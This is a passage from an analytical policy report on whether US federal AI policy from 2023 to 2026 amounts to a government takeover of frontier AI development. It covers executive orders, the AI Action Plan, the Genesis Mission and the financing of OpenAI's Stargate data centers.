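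On this account, outright government ownership becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis strikes. The most likely result resembles the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. Aschenbrenner himself made a similar comparison, to Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Cairo Review concluded that the United States was not near formal nationalization but that "Soft nationalization is already underway", and expected it to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. In each dispute, agencies find that they lack some power and ask for it.

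### What the claim of control still has to establish

The term "soft nationalization" can cover almost anything, which weakens this position. The government inspects nuclear plants, approves drugs and buys aircraft, but few people would say it has nationalized those industries. If every rule or contract for AI counts, the claim cannot be wrong, because no government was ever going to leave AI entirely alone. A reader made this objection to Cheng and Katzke, and one of them agreed that the term did not suit many individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight. Monitoring and oversight make up nearly all of the visibility stage, where most federal activity stood in June 2026. The label would not be very informative until the government was well into conditional permission.

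A second weakness is that federal control has not grown steadily. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his June 2026 order created a voluntary channel for early access to models and rejected licensing. The government therefore had less legal power to see inside the labs in mid-2026 than in 2024. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, describes the export controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's models that June as temporary.

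Informal pressure may have made up some of the difference. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models, regardless of the order's terms. Such pressure can be effective, but officials can drop it as quickly as they applied it, and outsiders have trouble measuring it. If Washington can delay or restrict American models without explanation, foreign customers also have a reason to switch to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves, and that risk could limit how far the pressure goes.

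Anderson-Samways and Delaney's two-part test gives a firmer standard. The three stages compare with it as follows:

| Stage | Decides when training starts and stops? | Acquires the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | No | No |
| Conditional permission | Only if officials can refuse or halt a training run | No, since blocking a release does not give the government a copy |
| Operational integration | Possibly, for models developed under classified contracts | Possibly, if the contract lets the government deploy the model as it sees fit |

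According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the second condition requires that the government be free to use its own copy of a model as it wishes, and regulating how the company uses the model does not count. Access alone is therefore not enough. Reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks show that it had access, but not that it could go on using the model if Anthropic objected.

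In March 2026, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would compel it to give the Pentagon access to any AGI it built. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy," according to the discussion site SoylentNews. This is OpenAI's view of its own contracts, and a court or a President might read the law differently. But if OpenAI is right, even a lab that works closely with the government failed the second half of the test.

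To show that soft nationalization amounts to the takeover Aschenbrenner forecast, its proponents would therefore need evidence that:

- federal officials can stop a frontier training run without the company's consent;
- the government holds a copy of the resulting model that it can use regardless of the company's terms;
- both powers cover the same model, and that model is the one that reaches AGI.

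They could fairly reply that this standard is too strict for their purposes. A government that decides which models the public may use has taken an important power from the companies, even if it never intervenes in a training run. That change would matter a great deal to the companies and their customers, but Aschenbrenner's claim was larger. He expected a government chain of command to decide whether to delay the next training run during an intelligence explosion, and control over releases would not let officials make that decision.

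### Where the three positions part

The skeptics, those who say the forecast is not yet due and those who see control without ownership accept most of the same facts. They disagree on four questions:

| Question | Skeptics | Not yet due | Control without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a takeover? | The government directs or owns AGI development | The government is in charge of the main effort, whatever its legal form | The government has the last word on important decisions at private labs |
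| How much does early policy reveal? | A good deal, since each private year makes reversal more expensive | Very little until officials believe AGI is near | A direction, since early access leads to later authority |
| Does private leadership survive a conflict with the state? | Yes, because the government needs the companies' talent and goodwill | No, once officials see AI as decisive in war | In name, while authority moves to the state |
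| What does a shock do? | It brings new rules and purchases, but rarely a takeover | It starts The Project | It adds levers, with ownership as a last resort |

People can define a takeover in different ways, but changing the definition partway through can make a wrong forecast look right. Someone who says in 2024 that the government will direct AGI development, and in 2028 that they meant pre-release testing, has changed the forecast.

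How useful early policy is for predicting a government takeover depends on whether officials favored private companies on principle or only as the best way to beat China. A decision that required the administration to give something up, such as refusing to take control after a serious theft of model weights, would be far more informative than speeches about free markets.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that AI firms and the state have no productive or predictable balance of power, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, said that an industry that takes people's office jobs and snubs the military will bring nationalization on itself. Whether such disputes lead to a takeover depends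 mainly on whether the government can buy a comparable model elsewhere. While several labs sell comparable models, the Pentagon can respond to a refusal by buying from a competitor, which leaves private leadership intact. If one lab pulls far ahead, a refusal will leave officials to choose between going without the best model and using compulsion.

Aschenbrenner differs most from Cheng and Katzke on how the government would respond to a shock. He expected fear to produce one enormous response, as Covid did, while they expected a response in proportion to the threat. In the most extreme of their illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the startup, takes over its staff and bans private research on the technique, but leaves the rest of the AI industry in private hands.

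The analogies officials use may also shape their response. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy. The Cairo Review warns that these analogies can be self-fulfilling, since a company that compares its product to a nuclear weapon gives the government a reason to control it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney have a similar worry about overconfident forecasts, which might lead other countries to start their own projects.

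A shock could also be financial, and none of the three positions deals with that well. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if investors lose faith in the two companies. Such a rescue would be nationalization in the ordinary sense, and the skeptics would have to admit they missed it. But its purpose would be economic, so it would not support Aschenbrenner's reasoning about war and espionage. It would meet the two-part test only if officials then decided when the rescued lab trained its models.

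## Federal AI strategy from the 2024 security memorandum to the Genesis Mission

The AI policy documents that Joe Biden and Donald Trump issued between October 2023 and November 2025 are the plainest evidence of whether officials favor private companies on principle or only as a way to beat China. They include a series of executive orders, a national security memorandum and an action plan. The presidents disagreed about how much the government should know about frontier training runs, but neither claimed the power to decide when a company's run starts or stops.

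### What Biden asked of the companies

Biden signed his main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. Its strongest clause used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, somewhat more than any known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological data the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies above the line had to report:

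- the training runs they were conducting or planning, and how they protected them from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Officials would have learned a great deal from these reports, including that a training run was under way before it finished. The order itself gave them little power to act on the information. It required no license or approval and did not let them halt a run, so a company could report a planned run above the threshold and proceed. The Commerce Department began demanding reports by January 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

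Biden issued his national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, four and a half months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. Biden acknowledged in it that the recent advances in frontier AI had happened mostly outside government, and he responded by helping AI companies stay ahead and guarding them. He told intelligence agencies to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign spies were most likely to attack. He made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the companies' main contact for testing, and gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

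The institute had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and it tested a new model from each before the end of the year. The companies cooperated voluntarily, and either could have withdrawn without breaking a law.

The last of the three measures was Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers for frontier AI. The companies would lease the land and pay all the costs of building and running the centers, and the leases would carry conditions on clean power, labor standards and security. Biden wanted the sites operating by the end of 2027. Under his plan, some of the largest training clusters in the country would have stood on government property in the period when Aschenbrenner expected The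 Project to begin, but private companies would still have owned the models. As landlord, the government would have had some influence in an emergency, but the leases would not have let it decide what the companies trained.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, in an order that canceled dozens of Biden's directives. He left the memorandum in place that day but gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The order on federal sites stayed in force for another six months.

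Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that hindered that goal. According to the AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, the order also required an action plan within 180 days.

Executive Order 14179 did not replace Biden's reporting duty, so the government lost its only legal means of learning about a large training run in advance, although it kept the voluntary testing agreements. The loss reflects the new administration's preferences, but any president can impose the duty again by executive order as long as Congress keeps the underlying statute in force.

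### The AI Action Plan

The White House followed with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. In its epigraph, Trump calls it "a national security imperative" for the United States to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) likewise describes a policy built around the race with China, with AI dominance as the foundation of national security. The White House thus justified its private-led strategy on the same grounds that Aschenbrenner had given for a government project.

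The plan's three pillars, according to White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy*, are accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* reports more than 90 federal actions under them. The plan has no legal force of its own and places no obligations on companies. Agencies must carry out each action under powers they already have. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

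Most of the first two pillars consists of cutting back existing rules and guidance. GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race* highlighted the instruction to agency heads to review Biden-era AI rules and revoke any that might impede innovation. The plan also asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, to re-examine investigations begun under Biden and seek changes to past settlements that burdened AI companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Data centers would get faster environmental reviews and access to federal land, and agencies would consider how heavily a state regulates AI when awarding AI funding.

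Trump signed three orders the same day:

- Executive Order 14318 sped up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and allowed the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and purchase agreements for qualifying projects. It also revoked Biden's order on federal sites.
- Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", limited federal purchases of language models to those that officials consider truthful and ideologically neutral.
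- Executive Order 14320 set up a program to export American AI to allies as complete packages of chips, models and applications.

The permitting order kept Biden's central idea of offering federal land to private builders but dropped his clean-power conditions. Within a day, the Energy Department had chosen four of its own properties for data centers, including sites at Oak Ridge, which had enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, and the Idaho National Laboratory. Both presidents wanted companies to build data centers on nuclear-weapons and laboratory land and expected the companies to own them.

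Of the three orders, only the one on "woke AI" addresses how models behave, and it does so through federal purchasing. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to the government and train its models as it pleases, though a large customer's preferences can influence what a company builds for everyone.

### What the plan gives the state

Deregulation is only part of the plan. Several of its actions increase what the government knows about frontier AI or prepare it to use more of it:

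| Task | Who leads in government | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national security dangers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with agencies expert in weapons and cyberattacks | Take part as partners, with no duty to submit a model or wait for approval |
| Protecting AI from hackers and disloyal employees | Pentagon, Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Work with officials while running their own security |
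| Standards for high-security data centers | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and the standards institute | Build to the standards if they want the work |
| Priority access to compute in a national emergency | Pentagon | Sign agreements in advance |

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025 and kept it as the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. The plan widened its work, telling it to build evaluations with the national security agencies, recruit researchers, and examine Chinese models for security flaws and signs of Communist Party propaganda. Trump's officials had campaigned against much of what "safety" stood for under Biden, but they kept the testing office and its method. Because both administrations have supported pre-release testing, it is one of the likelier parts of federal policy to grow.

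The security clause addresses the theft of secrets from the labs, which Aschenbrenner wanted to prevent by moving researchers to a secure site. The plan left the researchers, the weights and the responsibility for guarding them with the companies, and offered help from the agencies with the most counterintelligence expertise. If the help works, it removes one of the main reasons for a takeover. But if it fails conspicuously, officials will already have working relationships with the labs' security staff and a record of the security measures the labs did not take.

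The clause on emergency compute comes closest to the war-like conditions in Aschenbrenner's scenario. It calls for the Pentagon to make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure that give the military priority access to their machines during a major conflict. This is more limited than what he describes, because priority access lets the military run AI systems when demand is high but does not entitle it to a model that a company is training on the same machines. A cloud provider that had to hand over part of a cluster might still suspend a training run for weeks. Even then, the arrangement would meet neither half of the IAPS test, because no official would have decided whether the run should continue and the government would have no copy of the model.

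The plan gave the clause no deadline or budget. The clause was still a sign of intent, because it was the only part of the plan that addressed what the government would need from the AI industry in a crisis. It called for securing computing power by contract in advance, but not for authority over the developers.

### The Genesis Mission

Four months later, on November 24, 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made the same comparison in 2024. The Energy Department, which would run the mission, inherited its national laboratories from the Manhattan Project.

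Unlike the Manhattan Project, which existed to build one weapon, the Genesis Mission exists to apply AI to science. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI" do not appear in the order. The Energy Department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, traced the idea to the Action Plan, which had promised to create the world's largest and best collection of AI-ready scientific data.

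The mission centers on the American Science and Security Platform, which links the supercomputers of the department's 17 national laboratories with secure cloud computing, federal datasets, AI agents and automated laboratories. Researchers use it to train "scientific foundation models", which are models for particular fields such as materials or biology. The order gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computing resources, and 270 days, or until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

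The order treats companies as partners. It directs the Secretary to draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models, and to set clear policies on who owns, licenses and commercializes any intellectual property. It does not give any official a say in what a company trains outside the mission. The order contains no budget, and it states seven times that its instructions are subject to available appropriations.

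By July 2026 the mission had spread well beyond the Energy Department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies and challenges ranging from the causes of childhood cancer to power-grid planning. For the military challenges, the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of components for conventional and nuclear weapons. This links Genesis to the weapons complex, but as a tool for making weapons, whereas in Aschenbrenner's account the AI itself was the weapon.

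Federal use of the word "superintelligence" can be a misleading sign of The Project. On October 8, 2026, the Department of Energy headlined its latest grants as awards to advance "Super Intelligence for Science", adopting the President's preferred term. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, the money went to work such as a simulated copy of a fusion device, the management of geothermal reservoirs, an AI system for designing chips that survive intense radiation, and a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures. These are ordinary research grants to ambitious teams.

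### Where the money comes from

The $5 billion in federal commitments is less certain than it looks, because about a quarter of it depends on the Pentagon's plans for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon plans to contribute over $1.3 billion that year, compared with more than $200 million the year before, according to GovCon Wire. The National Science Foundation put in $380 million for 20 automated laboratories and smaller sums for data. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the mission, has also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Clare Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

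Congress has been less willing than the White House to fund the Genesis Mission. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, published in late November 2026, Gil said of the mission that "there's no doubt we're limited", and that he had no bigger priority than Congress. Both chambers had rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft capped Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, but the two figures cover different spending, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much lawmakers cut. The department was running on stopgap funding at the previous year's level, due to expire on December 11.

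The Genesis Mission is small next to the Manhattan Project, to which the government compared it. All federal commitments and company pledges for Genesis total about $7.5 billion over several years, while a modern Manhattan Project would cost roughly $100 billion a year at its peak. The government's computing capacity is also small. According to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), the Energy Department's supercomputers total about 230 megawatts, little more than twice the minimum size for a single private data center to qualify for Trump's faster permits.

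Companies joined the Genesis Mission early. In December 2025 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. Some companies had signed memorandums of understanding or had projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed formal interest, according to *Trump Administration's Genesis Mission Enlists 24 AI Companies for Scientific Research*. By late 2026 the Genesis Mission Consortium, the body through which outside organizations take part, had about 70 members.

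The most widely reported figure is the $2.4 billion that technology companies pledged on October 8, 2026. The company amounts in MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* do add up to that total:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
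| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

The total still needs careful handling because the companies promised computing credits and software, not cash. A company that prices its own credits can pledge a large amount at a much lower cost to itself. The White House fact sheet behind the figure, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), gives no delivery period, division among agencies or method of valuation, as The Vanguard USA pointed out in *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

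The October pledges also overlap with earlier ones. The Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, including cloud computing, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. If the October pledges had all been new, the running total would have passed $3.2 billion. In November, Gil's office and FedScoop both put it at $2.5 billion, so the October total probably includes most of the July commitments. Google, for example, had already offered $40 million in tokens and cloud credits in July, along with access to research tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

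About a fifth of the $2.4 billion comes from frontier developers, and most of the rest from sellers of chips and computing. All of these companies have commercial reasons to take part. Scientists who learn to use a company's models and chips become its customers when the credits run out, and *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the department's $293 million call for research proposals. Participation is optional. xAI and Microsoft were on the December 2025 list but made no pledge in October, and Meta was on neither list.

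### Why Genesis does not meet the two-part test

Genesis superficially resembles the consortium that participants in the IAPS workshop thought was the most likely form of government-led project. The government has brought rival labs into one national effort, which has a security platform and has been compared to the Manhattan Project. But Genesis members build their models separately and give the government access to the finished products, whereas labs in the workshop's consortium would pool their work to build an advanced system under government coordination.

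The result of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test depends on which models one has in mind:

| Kind of model | Who decides when training starts and stops? | Does the government acquire it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' general models, which Genesis researchers use through credits | The company | No, it gets access for a time |
| Scientific models that Genesis teams build on federal machines | The team, within the funding and computing time that officials grant | In part, through rights to use the results |
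| A general frontier model built by a national laboratory | The government | Yes, but the published awards include no such project |

The scientific models come closest to meeting the test. Officials choose the projects, the laboratories often own the machines, and the department can stop funding the work. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government receives rights to use them. A small model of RNA folding could therefore meet much of the test without being AGI. Only the companies' general models are candidates for AIR-10, the level of AI that the workshop was forecasting, and Genesis meets neither half of the test for those models.

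In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, argued that Genesis is a scientific platform for government laboratories and has no means of organizing the industry. He proposed adding a National AGI Consortium, which Congress would reauthorize every five years. Unlike in The Project, private companies would hold a majority of the consortium's board seats, and it could not develop AGI products of its own. It would help competing companies build AGI by arranging power, shared computing and basic research, so Genesis would fail the test even with the consortium.

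In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urged the President to aim Genesis at curing cancer before the end of his term. He also urged him to seek a voluntary accord, separate from Genesis, under which developers would spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users. Changing how the frontier companies use their compute would be a much larger intervention than anything in Genesis.

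The mission could still make a later project easier to start. The order calls for a platform capable of large-scale model training, secure handling of classified data, vetting of outside users and ready-made agreements for sharing models. The Energy Department has asked industry for ideas on "transformational" AI models and on AI for national security. Each year the Secretary must report to the President on any new authorities the mission needs. If the government decided in 2027 to build a frontier model under its own direction, the laboratories would be an obvious place to house it, and some of the legal paperwork would already exist. The project would still need far more money and computing power, and the government would have to persuade or compel several hundred of the best researchers to join.

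As of December 2026, none of that was under way in public. Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reported about 300 teams in all 50 states working on 33 national challenge projects. FedScoop reported that Gil planned more grants, more fellowships and further work on the platform for the coming year, and he called the mission a "decade-long endeavor". The mission's timetable runs years past the end of 2028, when Aschenbrenner's window closes.

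### What strategy documents can show

These documents show fairly clearly that, in normal conditions, both administrations intended companies to fund, build and own frontier AI, while the government bought the products, tested some of them and helped to protect the rest. Biden wanted more information than Trump did and attached more conditions to federal land. Neither president asked for the authority to start or stop a training run, even in a national security memorandum written to consider AI as a strategic weapon.

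A president can quickly reverse such intentions. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order less than 15 months after it was signed, and Biden's order on federal sites after about six months. The documents of 2023 to 2025 are therefore consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast, which allowed for this kind of policy until a shock.

The published record is also deliberately incomplete, since Biden's memorandum had a classified annex. The budget is harder to hide, and harder for a president to change by order, because Congress has to approve the money. The Trump administration requested $1.2 billion for the office at the center of its Manhattan Project comparison, and both chambers rejected the request.

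## Stargate and who pays for frontier computing

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. So far private companies have paid for nearly all of the chips and power. The best-known example is Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. If investors will pay for everything AGI needs, the government has one less reason to run its own project. But the private buildout involves large debts and depends on public permits, and either could lead the government to get involved.

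### The announcement

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump presented Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to Just Security, Trump described it as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised executive orders to make sure the data centers had enough energy.

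OpenAI worded its own statement more carefully. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and will begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The partners divided the work as follows:

- **SoftBank** took financial responsibility, and Son became chairman.
- **OpenAI** took operational responsibility. It was also the only customer, since the data centers were for its exclusive use.
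- **Oracle** invested and helped to build and operate the computing system.
- **MGX**, a state-backed investment fund from Abu Dhabi, invested.
- **Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia** joined as technology partners but were not among the initial investors.

No American government agency invested in Stargate, and the only state with an indirect share was a foreign one. OpenAI still presented the venture as a "strategic capability" for protecting the United States and its allies. Some of the work predated the announcement. Data Center Dynamics thought the first site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe.

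### From a joint venture to separate contracts

Companies usually combine three kinds of financing to build a campus of this size:

- **Equity** is the owners' own money. The owners hold the site and take the first losses.
- **Debt** covers much of the rest. The owners borrow against the site and the rent that a tenant has promised to pay.
- **A lease or computing contract** lets an AI developer use the site for a number of years without owning it.

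The January announcement named equity investors, but Stargate has since run mostly on leases and computing contracts. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, the partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centers itself, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.

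OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to supply 4.5 gigawatts of capacity (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). OpenAI and Oracle share the cost of delays and overruns, as well as any savings. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026) put the contract at about $300 billion over five years. OpenAI's deal with SoftBank is for a campus in Milam County, Texas, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns. OpenAI agreed to sign a long lease on the campus and controls its design.

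By April 2026 Stargate had become an umbrella name for OpenAI's separate infrastructure deals. Exame reported that one person had told the Financial Times they no longer knew what the name meant.

The largest deal came four months later. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI had signed a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SB Energy will own and operate the campus, and plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines to supply it.

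By late 2026 five of the main American sites stood as follows:

| Site | Size | Who owns or builds it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | About 1.2 GW | Crusoe developed it and Oracle leases it | Partly running since 2025; OpenAI dropped a planned expansion |
| Milam County, Texas | 1 GW | SB Energy owns it and OpenAI leases it | Construction began in October 2025 |
| Shackelford County, Texas ("Frontier") | Permit for 2.6 GW of gas power on site | Vantage Data Centers is building it for OpenAI | Under construction |
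| New Mexico | Computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips projected for the end of 2028 | Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them | Under construction |
| Ohio | 10 GW | SB Energy owns it and OpenAI leases it | First 0.8 GW due in 2028; construction runs to 2032 |

The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023. The New Mexico projection comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Much of the new capacity should arrive in 2028, the latest year Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start.

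Because OpenAI rents so much of its computing, other companies depend on its payments to repay their debts. Lenders wanted a stronger guarantor for the Ohio campus, and Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, and to make up the difference in value, up to $105 billion, if SB Energy then has to sell the site. Nvidia has a motive to do this because the campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips, but it is also guaranteeing its own customer's purchases.

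### Pledges and spending

The figures for Stargate and for OpenAI's wider plans measure different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | What the partners intended to invest over four years |
| October 2025 | Over $400 billion and nearly 7 GW | Planned investment over three years at six announced sites |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | All of OpenAI's commitments on data centers and chips |
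| February 2026 | About $600 billion | OpenAI's reduced investment plan |
| April 2026 | Over $600 billion and over 8 GW | Planned investment to the end of the decade, and capacity that OpenAI says it has secured |

These figures are all plans or contracts, so they don't show how much anyone has spent. OpenAI's gigawatt totals cover planned or secured capacity, and don't show how much is running. Adding the figures together could count the same gigawatt twice, because one contract can cover the chips and another the building that houses them.

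The partners probably did not invest the first $100 billion "immediately", since the company that was supposed to invest it still had no staff a year later. Oracle, Crusoe and others were spending on the sites in the meantime, but no public account gives the total. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that it was on a clear path to securing the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. The Information reported that it missed the target.

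OpenAI's plans shrank partly because its expected costs rose. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 5000억 달러 '스타게이트' 제동…오픈AI 전략 차질에 반도체도 영향 받나* reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of computing costs through 2030 from $450 billion to $665 billion.

The sites have done better than the joint venture. Microsoft took over capacity that OpenAI gave up in Abilene and at a data center in Narvik, Norway, so private demand for computing does not depend on OpenAI alone. A person close to Crusoe told the Financial Times that Crusoe considered Microsoft a more reliable tenant than OpenAI.

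### What the government contributes

The federal government's contribution to Stargate has mostly been permission and political support:

- **Permits and land.** Trump's July 2025 order sped up federal permits for large data centers and opened federal sites to private builders.
- **Power.** The Energy Department proposed in October 2025 that federal regulators set standard rules for connecting very large electricity users to the grid, which would replace a patchwork of state procedures. OpenAI welcomed the proposal.
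- **Tariffs.** In April 2025 Trump exempted computers and chips from his broad new tariffs. Later that year he put duties of 50% on steel, aluminum and some copper products, which make data centers and power lines more expensive.
- **Diplomacy.** In May 2025, shortly after Trump visited Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and its partners announced a Stargate campus there. The campus depends on American export licenses for its Nvidia chips.

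Except for the export licenses, these measures affect how quickly and cheaply companies can build. None of them gives officials a say in what OpenAI trains or a copy of its models.

Washington does not control all the permits, either. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported in November 2026 that Texas had approved 620 gas engines for the Frontier campus, replacing a permit for 210 engines that would have met less than half of the campus's needs. Texas had just resumed such approvals after a two-month pause. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state sets new guardrails, but she conceded that she could not stop projects that already had permits. Governments therefore have most of their permitting leverage before construction starts, and by 2028 the companies will already hold permits for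 many of the important campuses.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She meant that lenders would charge less and lend more if the federal government promised to cover losses. Wingrove reported in *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar* that her remarks quickly caught the attention of investors and White House advisers.

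David Sacks responded on November 6 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the United States had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. He added that the government aimed to make permitting and power generation easier (Dataconomy, 2025). Other officials told Wingrove anonymously that a backstop was not under consideration.

That same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees, but only for American chip factories. According to Common Dreams, he had said in an interview released that week that because AI's economic impact would be so large, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." The statements are compatible because a company can decline a formal guarantee and still expect the government to step in during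 a crisis.

OpenAI had in fact asked for public money ten days earlier, though in another form. In a letter to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), made three requests that would shift costs to taxpayers:

- Congress would extend a tax credit for chip factories to the makers of grid equipment and AI servers, and to AI data centers themselves.
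- The government would offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to American manufacturers of items such as transformers, copper and electrical steel.
- The government would build up a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, processed rare earths and raw materials for chips.

The loans and guarantees were for OpenAI's suppliers, so Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees. But the tax credit would have helped pay for the data centers directly. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment for chip factories that enter service after 2025. At the higher rate, a credit on all $500 billion of Stargate could have cost the Treasury up to $175 billion, far more than anything Congress was considering for AI at the time.

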